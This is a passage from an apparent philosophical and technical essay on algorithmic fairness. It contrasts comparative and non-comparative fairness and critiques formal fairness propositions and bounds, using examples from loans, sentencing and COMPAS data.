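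Hellman's defence works well against the argument from definition, but less well against another point that Simons makes. He notes that race can affect the outcome of an application only by helping or harming some applicants relative to others. Few opponents of racial preferences would object if a university recorded each applicant's race and then ignored it. Hellman can reply that race affected the outcome if this applicant would have got a different answer with a different race on her form. This compares the applicant only with another version of herself, but Hellman's own definition rules out comparisons with hypothetical people as well as real ones. Hellman would have to say that the wrong is that race played a part, and that the comparison is only evidence that it did.

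Auditors make this kind of comparison when they change the name on a CV and run it through the system again. The test is comparative, but it doesn't settle whether the wrong is that candidates with one kind of name do worse or that the system used the name at all. Someone who holds the second view should object even if changing the name helps and harms every group equally often.

### What it takes to put a wrong right

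The two kinds of wrong need different remedies. If one offender gets five years and the other gets ten, the judge can remove the inequality by cutting the longer sentence, raising the shorter one, or giving both offenders the same sentence in between. If the law entitles an offender to five years and the judge gives him seven, only a five-year sentence corrects the wrong, because giving everyone else seven years would still leave him with two years too many.

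Simons accepts this difference but thinks Hellman overstates it. Some non-comparative rights can be satisfied in more than one way. If an offender deserves between three and five years, any sentence in that range gives him his due. Comparative rights can also rule out some ways of equalising treatment, as when American statutes forbid employers to equalise pay by cutting it. The motive for a remedy can matter too. A town that closes its public swimming pool rather than admit Black swimmers has removed the difference in access, but Simons thinks it is plausible to call the closure a comparative injustice if the motive was racist.

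The two kinds of right can also conflict within one case. Simons imagines a judge who gives an offender three years and then realises that she should have given him five. The law forbids her to increase a sentence once she has imposed it. She must then sentence a second offender who played the same part in the crime, and Simons thinks she may legitimately give him three years as well, to avoid an inequality between the two. But an auditor who takes five years as the reference outcome for both would count two wrong sentences, whereas giving the second offender five years would have left only one.

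Levelling down is a practical problem in machine learning because many methods for making software fairer aim to close gaps between groups. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise these methods for often achieving equality by making the better-served group, or even every group, worse off.

Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which patients to send for a cancer scan. Among its patients are 100 men and 100 women who have the disease. The software picks out 90 of the men and 70 of the women, so it fails equal opportunity by 20 percentage points. The hospital could respond in several ways:

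| | Men found | Women found | Gap | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Levelling down | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Levelling up | 90 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| Partial improvement for women | 90 | 80 | 10 | 30 |

Levelling down and levelling up both satisfy equal opportunity perfectly, but levelling down leaves 20 more men with undetected cancer and helps no women. The partial improvement fails equal opportunity, although it finds ten more cases than the original software and harms nobody in the table. An auditor who looked only at the gap would prefer levelling down to the partial improvement.

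Levelling down is tempting because it is easy. An engineer can find fewer of the men by raising the score at which the software recommends a scan for them, or by randomly discarding some of those recommendations. Finding more of the women is harder. Lowering their threshold would find more of them but also send more healthy women for scans, and avoiding that requires better data or a better model.

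Mittelstadt and his co-authors propose setting minimum rates for every group. For a floor of r, one such requirement would be

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) ≥ r, for every group a

With r = 0.8, the levelled-down software fails for both men and women, and the partly improved software passes. Each group's figure has to meet the floor by itself, so harming one group can't help another to pass. But the floor doesn't rule out all levelling down, because the hospital could cut the men's figure from 90 to 80 for the sake of equality and still pass. An auditor who wanted to prevent that would also have to require that no group end up worse off than before.

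A floor also applies the non-comparative idea to groups rather than individuals. If the software finds cancer in 80 of the 100 women, it meets the floor but misses cancer in the other 20. Each of those 20 can claim that the hospital should have sent her for a scan. A higher detection rate for women would leave fewer of them with that claim, but it wouldn't weaken the claim for those who still had it.

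### Complaints about algorithms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several non-comparative complaints about algorithms. The most straightforward is inaccuracy. The software may be inaccurate in general, in which case everyone it assesses can object to being judged by it, or it may be accurate in general but wrong about one person, such as the woman who met the bank's conditions.

The encyclopedia gives the example of a bank whose training data includes several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted. The software learns to mark down anyone with that name, including a new applicant who would repay. If the pattern is pure coincidence and the name isn't standing in for race, the lower score is arbitrary. Kathleen Creel and Hellman argue that such arbitrariness isn't a moral problem in itself, but can become one when it shuts people out of important opportunities on a large scale, for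 example because every lender uses the same software, or different software trained on the same data.

Creel and Hellman's position gives Jamila a complaint when every bank refuses her, because she has lost all access to credit, even if comparing her with other banks' customers gives her none. But their position offers less support to someone whom only one bank refuses. On Feinberg's view, if that bank owed her a loan, it wronged her by refusing it, however many other banks would have approved one.

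Another complaint is that software judges people by generalising from others. The computer scientist Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), uses "individual justice" for the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. It is easily confused with individual fairness, which compares people with each other. Suppose a bank refuses two 22-year-olds with nearly identical files because most past borrowers of that age defaulted. The bank satisfies individual fairness between them, but each can still object that it judged her by what other young people did.

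Nobody can entirely avoid generalising. A loan officer who reads a whole file carefully still relies on the belief that people who have paid their debts in the past tend to pay them in the future. Simons makes a similar point about university admissions. Even if an applicant may submit anything she considers relevant, the university has to decide what counts and how much, and she can object that those criteria are imperfect too.

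Philosophers disagree about what follows. Some want decision-makers to avoid judging people by certain group memberships, such as race. Others want decision-makers to use more detailed information, so that the bank compares the 22-year-old with people more like her. The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson allows generalisations about groups such as races if the decision-maker also considers how a person's own choices set her apart. Frederick Schauer points out that fairness sometimes requires us to ignore differences between individuals. For example, airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying a weapon.

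The encyclopedia also discusses the complaint that people can't find out the reasons for the software's decisions. An explanation may help someone spot a mistake and correct it. If the bank told Jamila that her name had lowered her score, she could challenge it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people also need to know how decisions will be made so they can decide how to act, such as which debts to pay off before applying. Others think respect for a person requires an explanation even when it wouldn't change the result.

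A reference outcome helps an auditor assess the complaint about inaccuracy far more than the other two. Suppose the bank refuses a 22-year-old because of her age, gives her no explanation, and happens to be right that she wouldn't repay. If repayment is the reference outcome, a direct check would find the refusal correct. She may still have been entitled to a better process. To find out, the auditor would have to look at what information the software used and what the bank told her.

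Another question is how good a process someone can demand. Human decision-makers make mistakes, generalise about groups and often can't explain their decisions accurately, so flawed software may still treat applicants better than the loan officers it replaces.

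## Non-comparative fairness as a formal test

A philosopher can say that the bank wronged the woman by refusing a loan it owed her, but an auditor checking thousands of risk scores also needs to know how far a score can be from the right one before it counts as unfair. In work from 2020 and 2021, Telukunta and Nadendla proposed a definition and claimed that a system which passes their non-comparative test with a fair auditor will also pass the usual comparative tests. If that held in any strong sense, an auditor who found a system non-comparatively fair would not need to test separately for comparative fairness.

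### The definition

Let x be one person's file and X the set of all possible files. The auditor's judgement is a rule f, so f(x) is the outcome she thinks this person should have, which serves as the reference outcome. The system is another rule, g, and g(x) is the outcome it gives. The distance d measures how far apart two outcomes are, and ε is the auditor's tolerance. The system is non-comparatively fair within ε, with respect to f, if

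d(g(x), f(x)) < ε, for every x in X

On a ten-point risk scale, d can be the difference between two scores. If the auditor would give a defendant 4 and the system gives him 7, the distance is 3, and the system fails unless ε is more than 3.

Requiring the condition to hold "for every x" makes the test much stricter than an accuracy target. A system fails if it badly misjudges one applicant, even if it judges ten thousand others perfectly, so the test captures that applicant's complaint, which an average error rate leaves out. A pass is almost impossible to verify because X includes files that nobody has submitted yet, so an auditor who samples 500 files can prove only that the system fails.

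The distance has no direction, so a score that is too lenient counts as unfair just as one that is too harsh does. *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2022) describes an auditor who calls a tool unfair because it gave a low risk score to someone with a felony and several earlier offences. That person is unlikely to complain, so an auditor looking for victims should record whether each erroneous score was too lenient or too harsh.

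For yes-or-no decisions, the tolerance ε has only two possible effects. The distance is 0 if the system and the auditor agree and 1 if they don't, so any ε up to 1 requires agreement on every file, and any ε above 1 allows any decision.

In the formal model, the auditor judges each outcome "fair" or "unfair" without revealing f or ε. It may be hard to tell from her answers alone whether she objects because the score is far from her own or because she tolerates very little difference.

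The most important words in the definition are "with respect to f", because they mean that a system that shares the auditor's prejudices passes. Telukunta and Nadendla acknowledge this, so they try to connect their test to the comparative measures. They hope to establish that the auditor is fair in some familiar sense and then show that the system is therefore fair too.

### What the system inherits from the auditor

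The formal test starts with a version of individual fairness that has two thresholds. A rule is (κ, δ)-individually fair if any two people whose files are within κ of each other get outcomes within δ of each other. This is cruder than the original condition from Dwork and colleagues, under which the permitted gap shrinks as two people become more alike, because it permits the same gap δ for every pair within κ.

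Proposition 1 is that if the auditor's rule f is (κ, δ)-individually fair, and the system g is non-comparatively fair within ε with respect to f, then g is (κ, 2ε + δ)-individually fair.

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which is the fact that going straight from one point to another is never longer than going by way of other points. Take two similar people, x₁ and x₂. To get from the system's outcome for x₁ to its outcome for x₂, go by way of the two outcomes the auditor would have given:

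d(g(x₁), g(x₂)) ≤ d(g(x₁), f(x₁)) + d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) + d(f(x₂), g(x₂))

The middle step is at most δ because the auditor treats similar people similarly. Each of the other two steps is less than ε because the system's outputs are close to the auditor's, so the total is less than 2ε + δ.

Suppose an auditor gives two similar defendants risk scores of 4 and 5, and the system may differ from her by up to two points on each. (With whole-number scores, any ε above 2 and up to 3 sets this limit.) The system could then give them 2 and 7 and still pass her test, even though its scores differ by five points and hers differ by one.

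That guarantee is weak on a scale where scores can differ by at most nine points. If the system may differ from the auditor by four points, it could give 1 and 10 to two people she would have given 5 and 6, so the proposition rules out nothing. If the auditor scores similar people within one point of each other, the system would have to stay within one point of her on every file to keep its own scores for them within three points. Telukunta and Nadendla rearrange the formula in this way to screen new auditors against a benchmark whose biases are already known.

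The guarantee is weak because it has to cover the worst case, in which the system errs in opposite directions on two similar people. If the system instead erred in the same direction, giving the same two defendants 6 and 7, each score would be two points too high, but the difference between them would still be the correct one point.

Proposition 1 requires the auditor to treat similar people similarly, but it doesn't require her judgements to be right. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives the example of a judge who denies parole to every defendant. As an auditor, this judge would be perfectly individually fair, with δ = 0. Software that copied him would be individually fair and non-comparatively fair with respect to his judgements, but it would deny parole to every prisoner who deserved it.

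The comparative check on the auditor doesn't establish that f is a good reference outcome, because the proposition holds for any two rules that are close together, whether f came from an expert, a prejudiced official or another piece of software.

### The claimed converse

Telukunta and Nadendla claim that the converse also holds for individual fairness. In their loan example, they write that if the bank's system departs from the auditor's judgement, the system isn't individually fair either. If so, an auditor could detect wrong outcomes just by comparing similar people, without knowing what anyone should have received.

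A simple example shows that it is false. Suppose the auditor's scores run from 1 to 7 and the system adds three points to each one:

g(x) = f(x) + 3

The difference between any two people is the same under both rules, because the two threes cancel:

g(x₁) − g(x₂) = f(x₁) − f(x₂)

The system is therefore exactly as individually fair as the auditor for every choice of κ and δ. But it scores every defendant three points too high, so it fails the non-comparative test on every file whenever ε is 3 or less. An auditor who only compared defendants with each other would not find this error, even if she checked every pair.

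A system that gives everyone a 10 is another counterexample, since identical treatment always satisfies individual fairness.

Telukunta and Nadendla's 2020 proof of the converse relies on outcomes that can be arbitrarily far apart, so it does not cover the yes-or-no decisions and ten-point scales they go on to test.

Their 2021 paper has a different statement in its place. Proposition 2 is that if f is *not* (κ, δ)-individually fair, and g is non-comparatively fair within ε with respect to f, then g is not (κ, δ − 2ε)-individually fair. The proof takes the same route in the other direction. For some pair of similar people, the auditor's outcomes are more than δ apart, and

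d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ d(f(x₁), g(x₁)) + d(g(x₁), g(x₂)) + d(g(x₂), f(x₂))

The two outer steps on the right are each less than ε, so the step between the system's own outcomes must be more than δ − 2ε.

Suppose the auditor gives two similar defendants scores of 2 and 9. A system that stays within two points of her scores can bring them no closer than 4 and 7, so some of her unfairness remains. If she gave them 3 and 7 instead, the system could give both a 5, which would remove the unfairness.

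Proposition 2 is correct, but it is Proposition 1 with the auditor and the system swapped, not the converse. If two rules are close and one treats similar people similarly, the other approximately does too. The converse concerns what happens when the system is far from the auditor, whereas Proposition 2 still assumes that they are close.

The example with Proposition 2 shows a problem with the definition. A bank approves applicant A and refuses applicant B, who is equally deserving, and the auditor would have done the same. Telukunta and Nadendla say that this violates non-comparative justice because A didn't merit the outcome. But under their own definition the bank's decision is non-comparatively fair with respect to this auditor, since it matches her judgement exactly. They have switched from what the auditor thinks A should get to what A should really get, which is the concern of the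 philosophical idea behind the definition but isn't part of the definition itself.

### From individuals to groups

Telukunta and Nadendla also try to show that a system close to a fair auditor will treat groups fairly. The auditor would approve a share p(f, a) of group a, and the system approves a share p(g, a). The auditor satisfies statistical parity within δ if p(f, a) and p(f, b) differ by less than δ. Under Proposition 3, the system then satisfies parity within 2Mε + δ.

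The new symbol M comes from an assumption. They suppose that if two rules' outcomes are less than ε apart on every file, then the shares they approve in any group are less than Mε apart, for some fixed number M. Mathematicians call a condition of this kind Lipschitz continuity. Given the assumption, the proof only requires splitting the system's gap into three parts:

p(g, a) − p(g, b) = [p(g, a) − p(f, a)] + [p(f, a) − p(f, b)] + [p(f, b) − p(g, b)]

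The outer brackets are each smaller than Mε in size and the middle one is smaller than δ, which gives the result. (The published version has a wrong sign in one bracket, but this doesn't affect the bound.)

The bound depends heavily on this assumption, which often fails. Suppose a bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. The auditor would give every woman 0.50, and the system gives every woman 0.49. The two rules are 0.01 apart, yet the auditor would approve all the women and the system approves none. M would have to be about 100 to cover this case, making 2Mε about 2. That bound would be useless because the gap between two approval rates can't exceed 1.

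Dwork and colleagues also define individual fairness as a Lipschitz condition, but an auditor with a similarity measure can check whether a system meets it. Telukunta and Nadendla's condition is an assumption about all possible pairs of rules, and an auditor can't make it true by requiring it.

Dwork and her co-authors had already found a sounder way to get from individual fairness to a claim about groups. Each woman who applies for a loan can be paired with a man so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. If that average is 0.05, an individually fair system can't approve women and men at rates more than five percentage points apart. The paper proves that this average, known as the earthmover distance, is also the largest gap that individual fairness permits, provided that no two people are more than 1 apart. So individual fairness guarantees near parity only if the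 two groups' files are similar. If most women in the pool have weaker files than most men, an individually fair system can approve far fewer of them.

Propositions 4 and 5 extend the claim to equal opportunity and predictive parity. Telukunta and Nadendla omit both proofs, saying they resemble the proof of Proposition 3. That is reasonable for equal opportunity if the assumption is applied to people who would repay. Predictive parity is harder because it is calculated over the people a rule approves, and the auditor and the system may approve different people. Suppose the auditor would approve ten women out of 1,000, all of whom would repay. The system approves the same ten and another ten who would default. The auditor and the system agree on 99% of the women, but only 50% of the women the system approves would repay, compared with 100% of those the auditor approves.

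### Counting disagreements

A simpler bound for yes-or-no decisions follows from counting how often the system and the auditor disagree. It needs no Lipschitz assumption, and Telukunta and Nadendla don't give it.

Let r(a) be the share of group a on whom they disagree. Each disagreement can add or remove at most one approval, so the system's approval rate in the group can differ from the auditor's by at most r(a). The same holds for group b. Therefore

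system's parity gap ≤ auditor's parity gap + r(a) + r(b)

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans. The auditor would approve 60 of the men and 58 of the women, a gap of two percentage points. The system disagrees with her about five men and eight women. The gap is widest if the system approves five men she would have refused and refuses eight women she would have approved. It then approves 65 men and 50 women, a gap of 2 + 5 + 8 = 15 points.

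This bound is more practical than Proposition 3 because an auditor can estimate every term from a sample of files. It also allows some disagreement, whereas the original test requires perfect agreement on yes-or-no decisions. For equal opportunity, the same argument works if the auditor counts disagreements only among people who would repay.

The bound can't be used in reverse, because a small parity gap doesn't imply few disagreements. If four of the eight women are wrongly refused and the other four wrongly approved, the system approves 58 women, as many as the auditor would. In the extreme case, the system approves the half of each group that the auditor would refuse, so both have a parity gap of zero even though the system is wrong about everyone.

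Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the same inequality with the true outcome in place of the auditor's judgement. They wrote it the other way round, as a minimum for the system's errors:

error rate in group a + error rate in group b ≥ gap in true outcomes − system's parity gap

The Adult data set comes from the 1994 US census and records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Among the men, 31.0% did, compared with 11.3% of the women. A system that predicts high incomes for men and women at the same rate must have error rates in the two groups that add up to at least 19.7 percentage points, so at least one group's error rate must be 9.85% or more.

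The same reasoning applies to an auditor's judgements. If she thinks that 31% of men and 11% of women should get some outcome, a system that gives it to both groups at the same rate must depart from her judgements for many people. No system can then satisfy both statistical parity and non-comparative fairness with respect to her judgements, and someone has to decide whether to change the system or question her judgements.

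How much accuracy a system loses under parity depends in practice on the errors it already makes. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network to predict income on the Adult data, then retrained it with increasing weight on hiding each person's sex from a second network trained to predict it.

| Pressure to hide sex | Parity gap | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
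| None | 18.9 points | 27.5 points | 15.7% |
| Moderate (5) | 3.2 points | 29.5 points | 16.6% |
| Strong (50) | 2.8 points | 36.0 points | 20.1% |

Moderate pressure removed most of the parity gap and raised the overall error rate by less than one percentage point. The original network already made enough errors to satisfy the inequality at a much smaller gap, so retraining could shrink the gap largely by changing which errors it made. The bound would be more restrictive for a system that was nearly always right.

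### The tests on real data

Telukunta and Nadendla tested their propositions on three data sets: 5,278 records from ProPublica's COMPAS data, 1,000 from a German set of credit applicants, and 32,561 from the Adult census data. They wrote a short rule for each data set and treated it as an expert's judgement, so no human auditor took part.

The rule for the Adult data gives a yes to anyone with a bachelor's degree or higher. The rule for German credit approves people with savings above 500, a paid-up credit history and more than two years in work. These rules are crude but understandable, whereas the yes-or-no rule for COMPAS is very odd. It marks defendants as likely to reoffend if they have one to three earlier offences and a felony charge, or more than three and a misdemeanour charge. It marks everyone else as unlikely to reoffend. As printed, the rule therefore gives a better outcome to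 a man with ten earlier offences and a felony charge than to a man with one earlier offence and the same charge.

Few people would accept this rule as what defendants should get, but it does well on statistical parity. Its rates differ by two points between Black and white defendants and by five between men and women. Telukunta and Nadendla conclude that the simulated auditor is fair on this measure, then use the rule as a benchmark. A reference outcome can therefore pass a comparative check even when it makes no sense.

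The paper also concludes that the rules satisfy equal opportunity on all three data sets, although the COMPAS rule has a 12-point gap between men and women. It didn't set a maximum acceptable gap beforehand, so it is unclear what would have counted as a failure.

#### Individual fairness

Telukunta and Nadendla point out that Proposition 1 can't be tested on yes-or-no decisions. With ε = 1, it limits the distance between two outcomes to 2 + δ, but that distance is never more than 1. They therefore used COMPAS's ten-point scores and wrote a second rule that assigns scores based on age, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. It gives a 1 to someone with no earlier offences who faces a misdemeanour charge and a 10 to anyone with more than 24 earlier offences.

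This rule provides no score for a defendant with one to three earlier offences who is charged with a misdemeanour, so the condition "for every x" can't be checked.

The study measured how similar two defendants were using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features. The largest distance between any two defendants was 9.2, and the largest possible difference between scores was 9. The study concluded that the rule isn't individually fair because no pair of values for κ and δ works for all defendants. But δ = 9 always works, since no two scores can differ by more than that. A more useful test would check whether the rule keeps similar defendants' scores within a much smaller gap, which requires deciding how similar is similar enough and how large a gap is acceptable.

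In their 2022 paper, Telukunta and Nadendla use a clearer test. They sort defendants into clusters by sex, race, charge, age range and range of prior offences, and require the same score for everyone in a cluster. They report that the hand-written rule seems to pass and that COMPAS doesn't. However, the rule gives a 6 to a man with five prior offences and a 10 to one with 25, even when both are in the cluster of white men aged 25 to 45 with a misdemeanour charge and more than three prior offences. The rule would therefore fail the test too.

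#### Group fairness

To test the group results, Telukunta and Nadendla compared each data set's gap between groups with the bound 2Mε + δ. These are their figures for statistical parity:

| Data set | Groups compared | Gap under the hand-written rule | Gap in the data | Stated upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Sex | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.29 |
| COMPAS | Race | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.29 |
| Adult | Sex | 0.02 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
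| Adult | Race | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.70 |
| German credit | Sex | 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.32 |
| German credit | Age | 0.07 | −0.14 | −0.38 |

They conclude that none of the data sets satisfies statistical parity, because each gap is greater than its upper bound (for example, −0.13 is greater than −0.29). However, the proposition limits the size of the gap, regardless of which group does better, and a limit on size can't be negative. The right comparison is between 0.13 and 0.29, so the gap is well within the bound. The same is true of every row in the table.

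The results for equal opportunity and predictive parity have the same problem. In absolute value, none of those gaps exceeds its bound either, though one ties with it at 0.001. Four of the bounds are larger than 1, the largest possible gap, so no gap could exceed them.

Even with the signs corrected, the comparison provides little information. Telukunta and Nadendla had no independent value for M, so they estimated it from the differences between the hand-written rule's rates and the rates in the data. If M is the largest of these differences and ε is 1, any data set and any rule will satisfy the bound, because the three-part sum in the proof guarantees it.

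It is also a logical error to conclude that COMPAS lacks statistical parity *because* it fails the non-comparative test. In Proposition 3, closeness to a fair auditor is only a sufficient condition for approximate parity, so a system can fail the test and still have parity, like the one that approves the wrong half of each group. A gap of 13 points may well be too large, but the gap itself shows that without an auditor.

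These figures probably do not describe COMPAS. Telukunta and Nadendla used a column called "two-year-recid" as the system's output, but that column records new arrests, not COMPAS's predictions. In ProPublica's published counts, the share arrested again differs by 12 percentage points between Black and white defendants, while the share labelled medium or high risk differs by 24 points (59% and 35%). The reported gap of 0.13 is much closer to the difference in arrests. Similarly, the gap of 0.19 between men and women in the Adult data is close to the 19.7-point difference in actual incomes that Zhao and Gordon report.

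If so, the tests of statistical parity compared a made-up rule with what happened to people and didn't involve a decision-support system. In their 2022 paper, Telukunta and Nadendla call the rules arbitrary and drop the comparison with upper bounds. To test the bound on disagreements, an auditor would need the tool's own outputs and judgements of the same files by a person who hadn't seen those outputs.

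## The view that combines them: comparing how far people fall short of what they are due

Telukunta and Nadendla hoped that a system close to a fair auditor's judgements would also treat people fairly relative to each other. The philosopher John Broome connected the two questions differently in *Fairness* (1990). On his view, we first work out what we owe each person, usually without comparing her to anyone. We then judge fairness by comparing how much of her due each person gets.

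Broome says a person has a claim to something when we owe it to her. Not every good reason for giving a person something is a claim. Wu (2022), in *Fairness as comparative desert*, imagines a parent who wins a laptop and gives it to his daughter because she would use it to write games that her brother would enjoy too. His choice is sensible, but he doesn't owe her the laptop. Broome thought claims could come from needs, rights or debts of gratitude, and left a full theory of them to others.

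Fairness, for Broome, requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate this with Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. He has equally good reason to repay each man, so their claims are equally strong even though the amounts differ. If a is the amount of a man's claim and x is what he receives, proportional payments satisfy

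x₁ / a₁ = x₂ / a₂

| Abram gets | Benvolio gets | Abram's claim met | Benvolio's claim met | Proportional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 33% | No |
| 5 | 15 | 25% | 25% | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | Yes |

Paying each man 20 makes the payments equal, but it repays Abram in full and returns only a third of Benvolio's money.

Claims can also differ in strength. Wintein and Heilmann describe two partners in a project worth 20. Anna worked on it one day a week and Beta three, so Beta's claim is three times as strong, and the fair shares are 5 for Anna and 15 for Beta. Anna's share depends on how much Beta worked, whereas Romeo owes Abram 20 no matter whom else he owes.

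### Why paying nobody can count as fair

In the last row of the table, Romeo keeps all 40 and still treats the two men with perfect fairness, because he satisfies their claims to the same degree. Broome accepts this. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Broome thinks we should satisfy claims and should satisfy them proportionally, but that only the second requirement belongs to fairness. Romeo therefore wrongs both men by keeping the money, but he does not treat them unfairly.

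Other considerations can also outweigh fairness. A doctor with one kidney and two equally needy patients would be perfectly fair if she gave it to neither, but she should obviously give it to one. Broome would have her hold a lottery. This treats the patients' equal claims equally in one respect, by giving them equal chances, although only one gets the kidney. The lottery is therefore fairer than picking a patient but less fair than wasting the kidney. Broome's main argument for his theory is that it explains the value of lotteries better than its rivals do.

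This view also helps explain what is troubling about courts that assign judges by lottery. In the kidney case, no one can be helped without unequal outcomes. Courts can't justify unequal sentences this way, because giving one defendant a short sentence doesn't prevent them from giving another defendant the same.

When claims differ in strength, Broome suggests giving the stronger claimant a better chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker finds this implausible when one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save a finger, since giving the second person even a small chance puts the first person's life at risk. Piller replies that a weighted lottery distributes chances fairly, but its outcome can be very unfair if the good goes to someone with a much weaker claim. He would hold the lottery if the chances were 51% and 49%, but at 90% and 10% he would give the good to the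 stronger claimant.

Hooker's more basic objection is that Broome leaves out part of fairness. Suppose a man owes Gertrude and Harold £10 each, has only £10, and burns it. Hooker thinks the man has treated them equally but unfairly, and that fairness requires him to pay each £5.

Wu defends Broome on this point. Gertrude complains that the man still owes her money, and she could make the same complaint if Harold didn't exist. Wu calls this a matter of non-comparative desert and suggests identifying fairness with *comparative* desert, which concerns what people get relative to each other. He supports the distinction with an example of two pickpockets, Alex and Beth, whose crime carries a minimum of three months in jail. Alex gets one month and Beth gets two. Beth can complain that Alex got less, even though her sentence is lighter than she deserves.

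Wu also describes two basket weavers who trade their equally good baskets for grain. After a storm ruins the harvest, each gets half the usual amount. Both have less than they deserve, but Wu sees no unfairness.

The pickpocket example shows convincingly that the two complaints are different. The weaver example is weaker evidence against Hooker, because a storm caused the loss and nobody chose to withhold the grain. If the merchant had full barns and still gave both weavers half, many people would call that unfair.

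Wu's own criticism is that Broome says too little about who has a claim. A donor with two lottery tickets may give both to Oxfam without wronging another charity, but a doctor with one pill may not just choose between two equally sick patients. Wu thinks the difference is that treating patients fairly is part of a doctor's role. Similarly, someone auditing a bank has to settle whether the bank owes loans to people who meet its conditions or is merely free to offer them before she compares applicants.

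### A just distribution first, then the spread of departures

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, propose a similar two-step view for decision-support systems. They start with a theory of distributive justice, which describes how benefits and harms should be distributed among individuals. It might require that equally deserving people get the same, or that everyone gets enough. Because real systems never achieve this perfectly, an auditor has to check both the *level* of departures from the ideal (how far outcomes fall short overall) and their *spread* (whether some groups bear more of them).

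The overall shortfall from what people are due can be acceptable when the difference between groups is not, and the reverse is also possible. In one example from the literature, a teacher grades students who all deserve a B. She gives a B to everyone in one group and a C to everyone in another. If the second group is small, the grades as a whole are close to ideal, and only a comparison between groups reveals her bias. In another, a bank clerk tosses a coin for each loan application. He refuses about half of the people who would repay, which is far from ideal, but with enough applicants every group fares about the same.

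Parity measures require some rate to be equal across groups. Many writers have taken them to express an egalitarian ideal of justice in mathematical form. Hertweck and colleagues argue that they check only how departures from an ideal are distributed across groups, and that they do not supply the ideal itself. Most theories of justice concern individuals, and a group can have the right average while its members get very wrong outcomes. Parity measures have a purpose only because systems fall short of the ideal, since there would be no departures to compare if everyone got exactly what it requires.

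Applying an ideal to group averages instead of individuals can reverse the conclusion. Suppose each person needs 100 units of food to survive. In one group, 95 people have 101 units and five have none, for an average of about 96. In another, 95 people have 99 units and five have 200, for an average of about 104. Judged by averages, the second group has enough and the first does not, although 95 people in the second group are starving, compared with five in the first.

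Hertweck and colleagues would compare the share of each group that has enough. This is still a test of equality between groups, but the ideal behind it is that everyone should have enough, rather than the same amount. An auditor can therefore use an equality test without accepting equality as an ideal of justice.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) interprets the popular group measures as applications of a single principle of distributive justice, which is closer to the view that Hertweck and colleagues reject. The coin-tossing clerk's decisions pass a parity test but are plainly not what the applicants deserve. This makes him a strong counterexample if justice concerns individuals, but a less decisive one if justice can concern groups directly. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that the philosopher John Rawls explained one of his principles in terms of social classes.

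### The two steps inside the common measures

Equal opportunity fits the two-step view closely. The auditor first uses the reference outcome to identify the people who should get a loan. In Broome's terms, these people all have equal claims. The auditor then compares how often the bank fails to meet those claims in each group.

With predictive parity, the departures are mistaken approvals instead of mistaken refusals. The auditor compares the groups by the share of people approved by the bank whose reference outcome doesn't support the approval.

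The philosopher Sune Holm, in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), argues that such measures all apply Broome's idea of fairness and differ only in what gives someone a claim. As Castro and Loi explain his view in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, people with the same true outcome have equal claims under equal error rates, while people with the same prediction have equal claims under predictive parity. On this reading, ProPublica and Northpointe agreed about what fairness is but disagreed about which defendants to compare.

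Holm thinks that claims must rest on true outcomes. This is the more natural position, since a defendant can plausibly say that the court owes her release because she won't reoffend. It would be odd to base her claim on a prediction, which might be wrong. Castro and Loi are not convinced, but leave the question open.

Both measures start from a reference outcome, so any errors in that outcome affect them too. Suppose 100 women would repay their loans, but the auditor's records wrongly mark 40 of them as defaulters. The equal opportunity calculation then leaves out those 40, and the bank appears right to refuse them.

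The measures also do not capture the level of error. A bank that refuses 90% of the creditworthy applicants in every group satisfies equal opportunity, and so does one that refuses 10%. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) defines the common fairness criteria as equality of expected values across groups and treats performance as a separate quantity.

Castro and Loi find a further gap between these measures and Broome's theory. A fair lottery gives each person an equal chance, but equal error rates only guarantee equal ratios for groups. Most software is deterministic, so once an applicant's file is complete, the answer is fixed. If the bank refuses 20% of creditworthy women, that doesn't mean each of them had a 20% chance of refusal. Even a system that uses chance could treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, while giving Black women worse odds.

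In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, Castro tries to close this gap by asking what would have happened to a person if her race or gender had been different. He imagines a law school that admits applicants whose predicted first-year grade is above 3.7. A white man with an undergraduate average of 3.5 and an admission test score of 150 has a predicted grade of 3.8, so the school admits him. A Black woman who is just as capable and hardworking has an average of 3.0 and a score of 145, because racism and sexism have affected her results. Her predicted grade is 3.5, so the school rejects her. If claims to a place depend only on ability and hard work, the two have equal claims and the school has treated them unequally.

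To show this in a real case, an auditor would need to know how race and gender affect grades and test scores, which is much harder to establish than an error rate. Castro therefore treats unequal group rates as evidence that something may be unfair, not as the unfairness itself.

### Whether the combined view settles the dispute

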